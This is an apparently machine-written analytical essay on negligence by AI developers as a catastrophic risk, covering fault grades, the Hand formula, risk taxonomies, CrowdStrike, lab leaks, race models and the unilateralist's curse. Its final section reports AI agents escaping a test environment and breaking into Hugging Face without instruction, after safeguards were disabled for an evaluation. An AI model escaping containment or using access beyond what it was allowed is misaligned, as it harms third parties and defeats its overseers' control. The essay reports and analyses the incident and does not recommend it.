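# Negligent AI developers as a source of catastrophic risk

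## What makes a developer negligent rather than malicious

People who build, modify or run AI systems can cause great harm without wanting to. A company may release a model without checking whether it would help someone make a weapon, or may give an AI system control over files it does not need. Lawyers call such conduct negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable harm, whether or not the careless person noticed the danger. Malice, by contrast, means intending the harm. Negligence matters to catastrophic risk, the chance of mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, because one skipped precaution with a sufficiently dangerous system may be enough to cause a disaster that nobody wanted.

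### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers grade wrongdoing by the wrongdoer's state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures, has four grades. A person acts purposely if they aim to cause the harm, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. Someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly. Someone who should be aware of such a risk, but is not, acts negligently. An accident that reasonable care would not have prevented is blameless and falls below all four grades.

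A hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure, an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), acts with purpose. Someone can act with knowledge of a harm without wanting it, and the nearest case is probably Instagram, whose feeds run on recommendation algorithms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, found that the service did significant harm to teenagers' mental health, and that the company went on designing features it knew to be addictive.

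A grimmer example of recklessness is the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that investigators later established the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

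OpenAI researchers were negligent, or close to it, while training a version of GPT-2, an early language model. During a code cleanup, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce the text it should have avoided. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the model generated hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody halted it because the researchers were asleep. No one was harmed, but a bug in newly edited code is highly foreseeable, and an automatic stop would have taken little effort to add.

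The flaw in KataGo, a very strong Go-playing program, is an example of a blameless accident. Nobody knew about it until researchers devised an attack that let human amateurs beat the program consistently, and KataGo's makers could hardly have been expected to find it first. But the same conduct can become negligent once knowledge of a risk has spread. A developer who relied on a similar system today for something important, and never looked for such a flaw, would have less of an excuse.

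Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless person knows about the risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of driving with bad brakes, which is reckless if the driver knows about them and negligent if the driver never had them checked. They infer that developers who want to avoid negligence must test their systems extensively before deployment. A developer who tests a model, finds a danger and releases the model anyway is more culpable than one who never tested, but a rule that punished only developers who knew of a danger would give them a reason not to test.

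Victims who seek compensation sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that the actor's intent is generally irrelevant for most torts. Under the *Model Penal Code*, criminal negligence also requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which is more than a civil claimant has to prove. A developer with good intentions may therefore owe damages without having committed a crime.

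### Labs, fine-tuners and deployers

Carelessness takes different forms depending on who can take the precaution. Labs, which train models from scratch, decide how thoroughly to run safety evaluations, which are tests of what harm a model can do or does do. They also choose the safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from causing harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. A lab also decides whether to keep a model on its own servers or publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The lab cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it.

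Fine-tuners take an existing model and train it further on new data, often without any contact with its maker. Their typical mistake is to assume that the original safeguards survived the new training. Deployers use somebody else's model, increasingly as an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or changing files. The deployer decides which files, accounts and machines the agent can reach, and can be careless about that even if the lab that made the model was careful.

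One company may play more than one of these roles, and several people may share the fault for one event. In the Uber crash, for example, US transport safety investigators named the test driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause. They also found that the disabled brake would probably have prevented the crash. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the driver thought automatic braking was on. An engineer who disables a safeguard and a driver who relies on it can both be at fault, even though care by either one would probably have prevented the crash.

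### How much care a developer owes

The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from a court case about a sunken barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). Hand had to decide whether the owner of the barge *Anna C* shared the blame for her loss in New York Harbor. The barge's attendant had gone ashore at five in the afternoon on 3 January 1944. At about two the next day, the *Anna C* broke loose while a tug was moving barges nearby. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

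Judge Hand made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

B < P × L

Hand concluded that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it had to bear a third of the damages from the sinking. Part of his reasoning applies well to AI. Hand noted that in a crowded wartime harbour the company could reasonably expect other people to handle the barges hastily and without adequate care. By the same logic, a lab that knows its customers set up their agents in a hurry can hardly claim that it expected them to be careful.

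Suppose a lab could run a safety evaluation for $200,000, and that running it and acting on the result would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in harm. The burden of precaution, B, is $200,000, and the expected harm, P × L, is 0.001 × $1,000,000,000, or $1 million. Because B is less than P × L, the lab has a duty to run the evaluation. Skipping it would save $200,000 but impose $1 million in expected harm, a net loss to society of $800,000. The lab would keep the savings, while most of the loss would fall on strangers.

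P here has to mean the reduction in the probability of disaster that the precaution achieves, not the total probability. A weaker test that removed only a tenth of the chance would avert $100,000 in expected harm, and the lab could skip it without being negligent. Under the formula, the lab must run the original test only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. That threshold is hard to apply because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A developer can always propose a smaller P, and the most direct way to check it is often to run the disputed test.

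Developers could also argue that the benefits of AI agents are so large that even large-scale risks look small beside them, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts they will. The paper, which notes that Hand's formula is itself a debated account of negligence, answers that developers cannot claim to foresee the benefits accurately while pleading that harm is impossible to predict. A more basic problem is that B in the formula is the cost of the precaution, not the value of the product, so a model's benefits count only to the extent that the precaution forfeits them. If the $200,000 test in the example also delayed a release, and the delay cost society $2 million in lost benefits, B would rise to $2.2 million and the lab would no longer owe the test. If the test could run alongside other work without delaying the release, the benefits would not affect B, however large they were.

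Alongside the formula, courts use a standard of care, which is the level of precaution they expect of someone in the defendant's position. In the United States, they often look to industry custom to set it. Professionals are held to a demanding standard, so what *Operational Agency* (2026) calls a "reasonable AI developer" is a prudent expert, not a prudent layperson. Following industry custom is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly carried none, but a receiver was cheap relative to the cargo that was lost without one. Hand, who also wrote that opinion, warned in it that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. If most AI labs skip a cheap and useful evaluation, a court could find most of them negligent.

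If a malicious user was involved, developers might argue that the user's crime was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation between their own carelessness and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when the user relied on a sophisticated jailbreak, an input crafted to get round the model's safeguards, and not when those safeguards were weak to begin with. That seems right, because a developer who leaves a dangerous capability open to anyone who asks can foresee that someone will misuse it.

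### Where negligence falls in classifications of AI risk

Researchers have mostly classified AI risks by something other than fault, and each scheme puts the careless developer in a different category. The prevailing scheme in 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, divided risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that thinking about misuse leads to changing the motives or access of a malicious individual, while thinking about accidents leads to improving "the patience, competence or caution of an engineer". They added a third category, structural risk, for situations in which changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the danger.

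Negligence belongs under accident in this scheme because the accident perspective focuses on the incautious engineer, but it doesn't fit neatly. The engineers at Uber wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit, so competition and career pressure contributed to the decision about the brake. More careful engineers in the same jobs would have faced the same pressure.

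Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The user is the adversary in misuse, and the AI system is the adversary in misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms from the interaction of many parties. Shah and colleagues do not address mistakes because, they argue, standard safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should do the same for AI mistakes. This argument is sound for developers who follow standard safety engineering, but negligent developers are those who do not, and the scheme has no separate category for them.

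Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Negligence fits best under organizational risks, which include labs failing to invest in safety research, suppressing internal concerns or letting a dangerous model leak. Their main historical example is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which they attribute to "organizational negligence" at a time when the space race had largely subsided. Yet they also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents in complex systems are inevitable because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. If Perrow is right, some accidents in this category are nobody's fault, and a reasonable organization's duty is to keep them from growing into catastrophes.

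Carelessness also appears under their heading of malicious use, where they remark that "recklessness can be equally dangerous". They imagine a research team that releases an AI system with biological research capabilities, hoping to save lives. Even if every other team thinks the release is too dangerous, the least cautious team decides for all of them.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, chose accountability as their principle. They ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately, and arrive at six types:

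| Type of risk | What happens | Nearest rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many systems interact and no one is mainly responsible | Often none |
| Bigger than expected | The technology affects far more people or activities than its makers foresaw | Negligence or blameless accident |
| Worse than expected | A large, well-meant intervention does harm | Negligence or blameless accident |
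| Willful indifference | The makers are unconcerned about the moral consequences | Recklessness or knowledge |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals turn the technology to harm | Purpose |
| State weaponization | States use the technology in war | Purpose |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and it shows a gap in Critch and Russell's classification. They separate harms that the makers did not expect from harms that they ignored, but they do not separate the unexpected harms that the makers should have expected from the rest. In one of their stories, the makers should have expected the harm. A technology company releases an email assistant that learns from users' approval, and users approve more often when it makes them anxious about offending people. Over several years, a large part of the population grows distrustful. The makers later wish they had asked users how they felt about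 their email. In Hand's formula, the burden of precaution (B) would have been adding that one survey question.

Grey and Segerie leave the same gap, between accidents and indifference. They define accidents as unintentional failures that happen although developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices", and indifference as knowingly accepting a risk for the sake of revenue or market position. A developer who doesn't follow reasonable practices and doesn't know of the danger fits neither definition. They do list inadequate testing as a cause of accidents, but that is hard to reconcile with their definition. They treat both accidents and indifference as amplifiers, conditions that make misuse, misalignment and systemic harm more likely and more severe. It is sensible to treat negligence the same way, because a skipped precaution can enable a terrorist or allow a malfunction.

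### The dispute over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the older division of existential risk (x-risk), the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, into accidents and misuse. Krueger expected "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" of AI to be normal without regulation. Krueger argued that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, and that calling it misuse suggests they set out to do evil. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most people are merely selfish enough to trade some existential risk for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to using the two words as a dichotomy, not to either word by itself.

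Many of the replies disputed what "accident" means. John Wentworth associated it with a painfully obvious risk that someone failed to mitigate, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents while blaming Boeing, and said that "structural", Krueger's preferred word, sounds far more like a claim that no one in particular was at fault. Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, noting that the road safety field is giving up the word "accident", which to Coutu suggests that the speaker should not be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that the presidential commission on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Coutu would have preferred "incident" even in that case.

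Byrnes also defended the underlying distinction, arguing that newcomers tend to assume anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe means deliberate harm, so they need a word for cases where the people who switched the system on did not want the outcome. Seb Farquhar read Krueger's post as describing events that are negligent but unintended, and placed them between accident and misuse. This seems the best reading of the post, and the legal ranking of fault also puts them there.

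Evan Murphy then proposed saying "gross negligence" or "recklessness" instead of "accident". Rob Bensinger objected that a machine-learning researcher who hears of "recklessness risk" will think of an ordinary day at work, find nothing that feels reckless, and conclude that the warning is for somebody else. Bensinger also argued that such words draw people into arguments about developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI system.

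The first half of this objection applies more to "recklessness" than to "negligence", because recklessness depends on what the developer was aware of. Negligence in the legal sense does not depend on how the developer felt. A court compares what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done, so a developer with a clear conscience can still be negligent. The second half is a fair warning about how people talk, but a proper inquiry into negligence has to examine the system, because the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L) depend on what the system can do and where it runs. Establishing negligence requires identifying the missing precaution, estimating its cost and showing that the harm was foreseeable. Anyone who wants to prevent the next case must also ask what would have stopped the harm regardless of the developer's state of mind.

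Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point, but still had a reservation. He argued that blaming individual developers leads people to think the solution is for them to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. This is a reason to choose remedies that change the incentives, but it does not show that carelessness is the wrong diagnosis.

### What the distinction is for

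Careless developers respond to measures that a determined attacker will work around. A lab that has overlooked a danger may act once somebody points it out, whereas the same information may help an attacker. A lab that skips a $200,000 test may well run it if shared tools cut the price to $20,000. Liability would make the lab bear the $1 million of expected harm in the invented example, whether courts require proof of negligence or impose strict liability, which applies even if the developer took reasonable care. A protective default works even when developers or users aren't paying attention, because it applies unless someone changes it. Someone who wants to cause damage will pay for the tools, may not expect to be caught, and will switch the default off.

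A merely careless developer, unlike an attacker, is not looking for a way around safeguards, and people who test safeguards have to allow for this difference. For misuse, Shah and colleagues give the testers who play the attacker extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers can.

Recklessness makes the distinction between negligence and malice less clear. Uber's engineers had an emergency brake and turned it off. A default that protects against forgetfulness may do little to prevent a deliberate decision like that, made under pressure, so some threat of liability or regulation is probably necessary. Remedies for carelessness can also help against malice. In the case Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the bioweapon maker depends on a well-meaning team having released the model first. Persuasion, cost and the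 threat of a lawsuit can influence that team, even if they cannot influence the weapon maker.

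## Why carelessness could cause a catastrophe

Researchers who list the risks of AI name unintended harms about as often as intended ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers risks from earlier classifications, sorts them by whether the harm is the expected result of pursuing a goal. When it opened in August 2024, it held 777 risks, of which 37% were unintentional, 35% were intentional, and the rest had no clear intent. The database has more than doubled since then, so the shares may have changed. They also don't compare negligence with malice, because the intentional category includes harms from AI systems pursuing their own goals, and the unintentional category includes blameless accidents as well as careless ones. How often researchers describe a risk is also a poor guide to how likely it is, and the disasters that careless people have already caused are better evidence.

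### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update that crashed their computers. The update was for Falcon, a program that runs inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, to detect attacks. A fault there can bring down the whole machine. Falcon uses machine learning, but the faulty file contained ordinary matching rules, so this was not an AI failure. It is relevant here because one company's oversight did enormous damage through software with deep access to millions of machines.

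CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of the rule type listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule that CrowdStrike tested or shipped had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so Falcon never had to read that field. One of the rules in the July update required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, accessed memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

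CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type, but its 12 automated tests could not expose the fault because they all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program examined the July rules before release, but it was written on the assumption that Falcon would receive 21 inputs, so it approved the rules. Nothing in the build process compared that number with the number of inputs Falcon received. Falcon also lacked a bounds check for these inputs, a standard piece of code that prevents a program from reading past the end of a list.

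The most serious mistake was probably skipping a staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a few machines first and waits to see whether they fail. CrowdStrike already did this for changes to Falcon's code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), its staff ran each new version first, then early adopters did, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rule updates went out by a faster route that skipped these stages. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, too late for the machines that had already loaded it.

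If billions of dollars in damage counts as a catastrophe, carelessness caused one in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, with no attacker involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of them belonged to hospitals, banks and airlines. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Health care companies lost about $1.9 billion of that total, and six airlines lost about $860 million. The estimate is rough, because it was published five days after the outage, and it came from a company that sells insurance against such events. It also omits smaller firms and those outside the United States, so the full loss was probably higher.

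The missing checks were cheap to add. CrowdStrike wrote the build-time check on the day of the outage and added the bounds check six days later. Under the Hand formula, a precaution costing $1 million was worth taking if it reduced the chance of a $5.4 billion loss by more than 1 in 5,400. Staging has a less obvious drawback, because customers who receive an update last wait longer for protection against new attacks. But this update was meant to collect data on possible new techniques, and a few hours' delay would probably have made little difference.

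Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over a computer outage that caused it to cancel 7,000 flights. Delta put its losses at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, and alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) reported that a Georgia judge allowed the airline in May 2025 to try to prove gross negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the judge either to reject the case or to limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars" under Georgia law. If the lawyer is right about the limit, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2% of Delta's net loss, and the prospect of such a small payment would have given it little reason to test more carefully.

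An AI developer that updates a model for all its customers at once is in a similar position to CrowdStrike, but its mistakes may be harder to catch or undo. The crashes CrowdStrike caused were obvious, and it had a working version to go back to. A model that had become slightly more willing to help with dangerous requests would keep running normally, and if it were an open-weight model, nobody could withdraw it.

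### Laboratory accidents and attacks

The outage mostly cost money. For loss of life, the closest precedents involve pathogens, which both careless and malicious people have released.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later emigrated, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust, a supervisor failed to record this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from the Pirbright research site in southern England, most likely through leaking drains. The organizations involved had known for years that the drains were old but had not found the money to replace them. The virus infected no people, but the outbreak cost the government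 and farmers well over £100 million.

The influenza of 1977, if it was an accident, was far larger than either of these. It killed 700,000 people, according to a commonly cited estimate. The H1N1 virus that appeared in China and the Soviet Union that year was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so a virus that had been circulating in people for 25 years should have looked quite different. This one had most likely spent the time in a laboratory freezer. Researchers still dispute whether it got out through a leak or through a vaccine trial that went wrong, and few think that anyone released it to do harm.

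Terrorists have killed far fewer people this way. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. But that attack used sarin, a nerve agent. The cult had also sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and is not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though Ivins died before any trial and some scientists doubt the finding.

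On these figures, accidents have killed many more people than terrorists have, but that difference depends almost entirely on 1977. Without it, accidents killed 66 people and terrorist attacks with pathogens killed 5, or 18 if the sarin attack is included. One more event could reverse the order. Including attacks by states would change the comparison too, since the Japanese army's germ warfare in China in the 1930s and 1940s killed many thousands of people. The record is also incomplete. The Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on tainted meat for years, and laboratories have little reason to report an escape that makes nobody ill.

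Accidents may be more common because thousands of people handle pathogens every working day, while very few try to attack anyone with them. That explanation would also apply to AI, where ordinary developers far outnumber terrorists. But an attacker can choose the deadliest agent and the most crowded place, so the worst attack could be worse than the worst accident. Sverdlovsk is hard to classify, since a careless shift could kill so many people only because the laboratory was making a weapon. These events are too few to establish how accidents and attacks compare in general, but they show that a missing filter or an old drain can be enough to cause an outbreak when the material behind it is dangerous.

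### What competition does to precautions

The drains at Pirbright decayed without any rival to hurry the people responsible for them. Competition can make such neglect more common, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of how. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

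c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The number μ measures how much capability counts in the race. If μ is large, differences in skill dwarf anything a team could gain by cutting corners.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

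The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

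s = μ / (en)

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety and the probability is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability x, weak teams cut more corners than strong ones. The equilibrium level of safety is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, and the probability of disaster is

1 − μn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ < en − e + 1

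(en − e + 1)ⁿ / [(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, what matters is the leader's margin Δ over the second team. The leader keeps a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the second team has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The probability of disaster is then

1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] when μ < e

1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

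With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger, while adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, in which case extra teams make the race slightly safer. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

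The effect of information is more surprising, because the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader who learns that a rival is close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public leaderboards now rank the leading models, so today's developers are closer to the bottom row of the table. The information in the model concerns who is ahead, not whose system is dangerous, so this result is not an argument against publishing the results of safety tests.

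The teams in the model know exactly what risk they are running, so they are reckless, not merely negligent. Negligence would make the outcome worse. Suppose there are five teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, none of which knows any team's capabilities, and each sees only half the true chance of disaster. By the same reasoning, the gain from speed then always exceeds the loss each team perceives, so every team drops all its precautions.

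Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else. In reality, most of the harm can fall on strangers, so developers have even less reason to be careful. Uber's disabled emergency brake fits the model, but one case is not enough to test it. The model leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers who prefer a safe product, all of which could give developers a reason to be careful. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. A developer gives up some safety whenever it values being first more than avoiding the added risk.

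### The unilateralist's curse

In that model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. In practice, the order in which developers finish often doesn't matter, because any developer who has a dangerous AI system can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the step will be taken too often, even if all of them care only about the common good.

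In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England to Australia, reportedly remarking that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, so that its true value V* is below zero. Each of N developers estimates this value with some random error, and releases the model if the estimate comes out positive. If p is the probability that one developer makes an error that large, the probability that at least one of the N does is

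P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 5%, a single developer judges correctly 95% of the time. The probability that ten developers all judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With 50 developers, that chance is 92%. The 5% figure is invented, but for any p above zero, the chance that at least one goes ahead approaches 100% as the number of developers grows.

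A mistaken release can happen even if none of these developers is careless. Bostrom and colleagues assume that all of them judge equally well and without bias. A developer who skips safety evaluations judges less well, and the formula's result is very sensitive to that. If errors follow a bell curve and skipping evaluations doubles their spread, each developer's chance of a mistaken release rises from 5% to about 21%. The chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake rises from 40% to 90%.

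The formula also treats the errors as independent, which they probably are not. AI developers use the same benchmarks, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to overlook the same dangers. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistaken release would be 5% however many developers there were, but all of them would make the mistake together. In an intermediate case, there might be a 2.5% chance of a blind spot that misleads everyone, plus enough individual error to bring each developer's total chance of error to 5%. The chance that at least one of ten developers releases the model would then be about 25%, compared with 40% if their errors were independent. But the chance that all ten release it, leaving nobody in a position to object, would rise from practically zero to 2.5%.

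The unilateralist's curse also affects what reasonable care requires. A developer who learns that nine others have declined to release a similar model has evidence that its own estimate of the value of release is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before someone acts on it, assuming that true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, they can go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, each should wait for one above 1.

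People who cannot do such calculations can share what they know, hold a vote or defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. Asking other experts before an irreversible release usually takes little effort, so a developer who never asks could be negligent even if its own tests were thorough. Asking helps little, however, if the other experts would overlook the same risks.

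Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own advice, that people who defied the majority have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought this was wrong. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them, which would be no reason to keep the bias today.

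Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but narrowed its application, because society often catches individual errors at a later stage. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new molecule does little damage, since lengthy drug testing is designed to find side effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three. The release of an open-weight model fits this description especially well, because no later stage of testing can catch the developer's mistake before it reaches the public.

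### How far behind open-weight models are

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but the number of careless developers still matters because a small developer can download a capable model instead of training one. Those few companies make mistakes too, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Downloadable, or open-weight, models are not far behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through their makers' services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source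 AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

These figures may make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the fairer test. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

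The objection fails even on the longer estimates, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its rank. Suppose that on 3 December 2026 a closed model first became able to guide a novice through making a weapon. An open-weight model would have the same ability in early March 2027 if the lag were 93 days, or in early July if it were seven months. The leading labs might be much further ahead by then, but their lead would not make the older ability any less harmful.

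Because of the lag, tests of closed models show roughly what anyone will be able to download a few months later, and software companies can use those months to find and repair their own flaws with the closed models. But the repairs still have to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet gone out to users, to build working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker in that position does not need the best model, because the published fix reveals where the flaw is.

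Defences against disease take even longer to develop. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines at record speed, but regulators approved them about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which is longer than any estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. A delay also doesn't make developers more careful. A developer that would skip a $200,000 safety evaluation in December would probably skip it in March too, when the open model it downloads may be as capable as December's best closed model.

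## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

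The agents took thousands of actions that no person approved. But as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, people chose the goal, the test, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. OpenAI's staff also had at least three warnings in the seven weeks before the break-in, and people decided what to do about each one.

### Why OpenAI switched its safeguards off

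OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs such evaluations to judge how dangerous the model is and design safeguards to match. In its first public statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left out its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, and had made the models less inclined to refuse. With those safeguards on, the test would have revealed little about what the models could do for someone who got past them.

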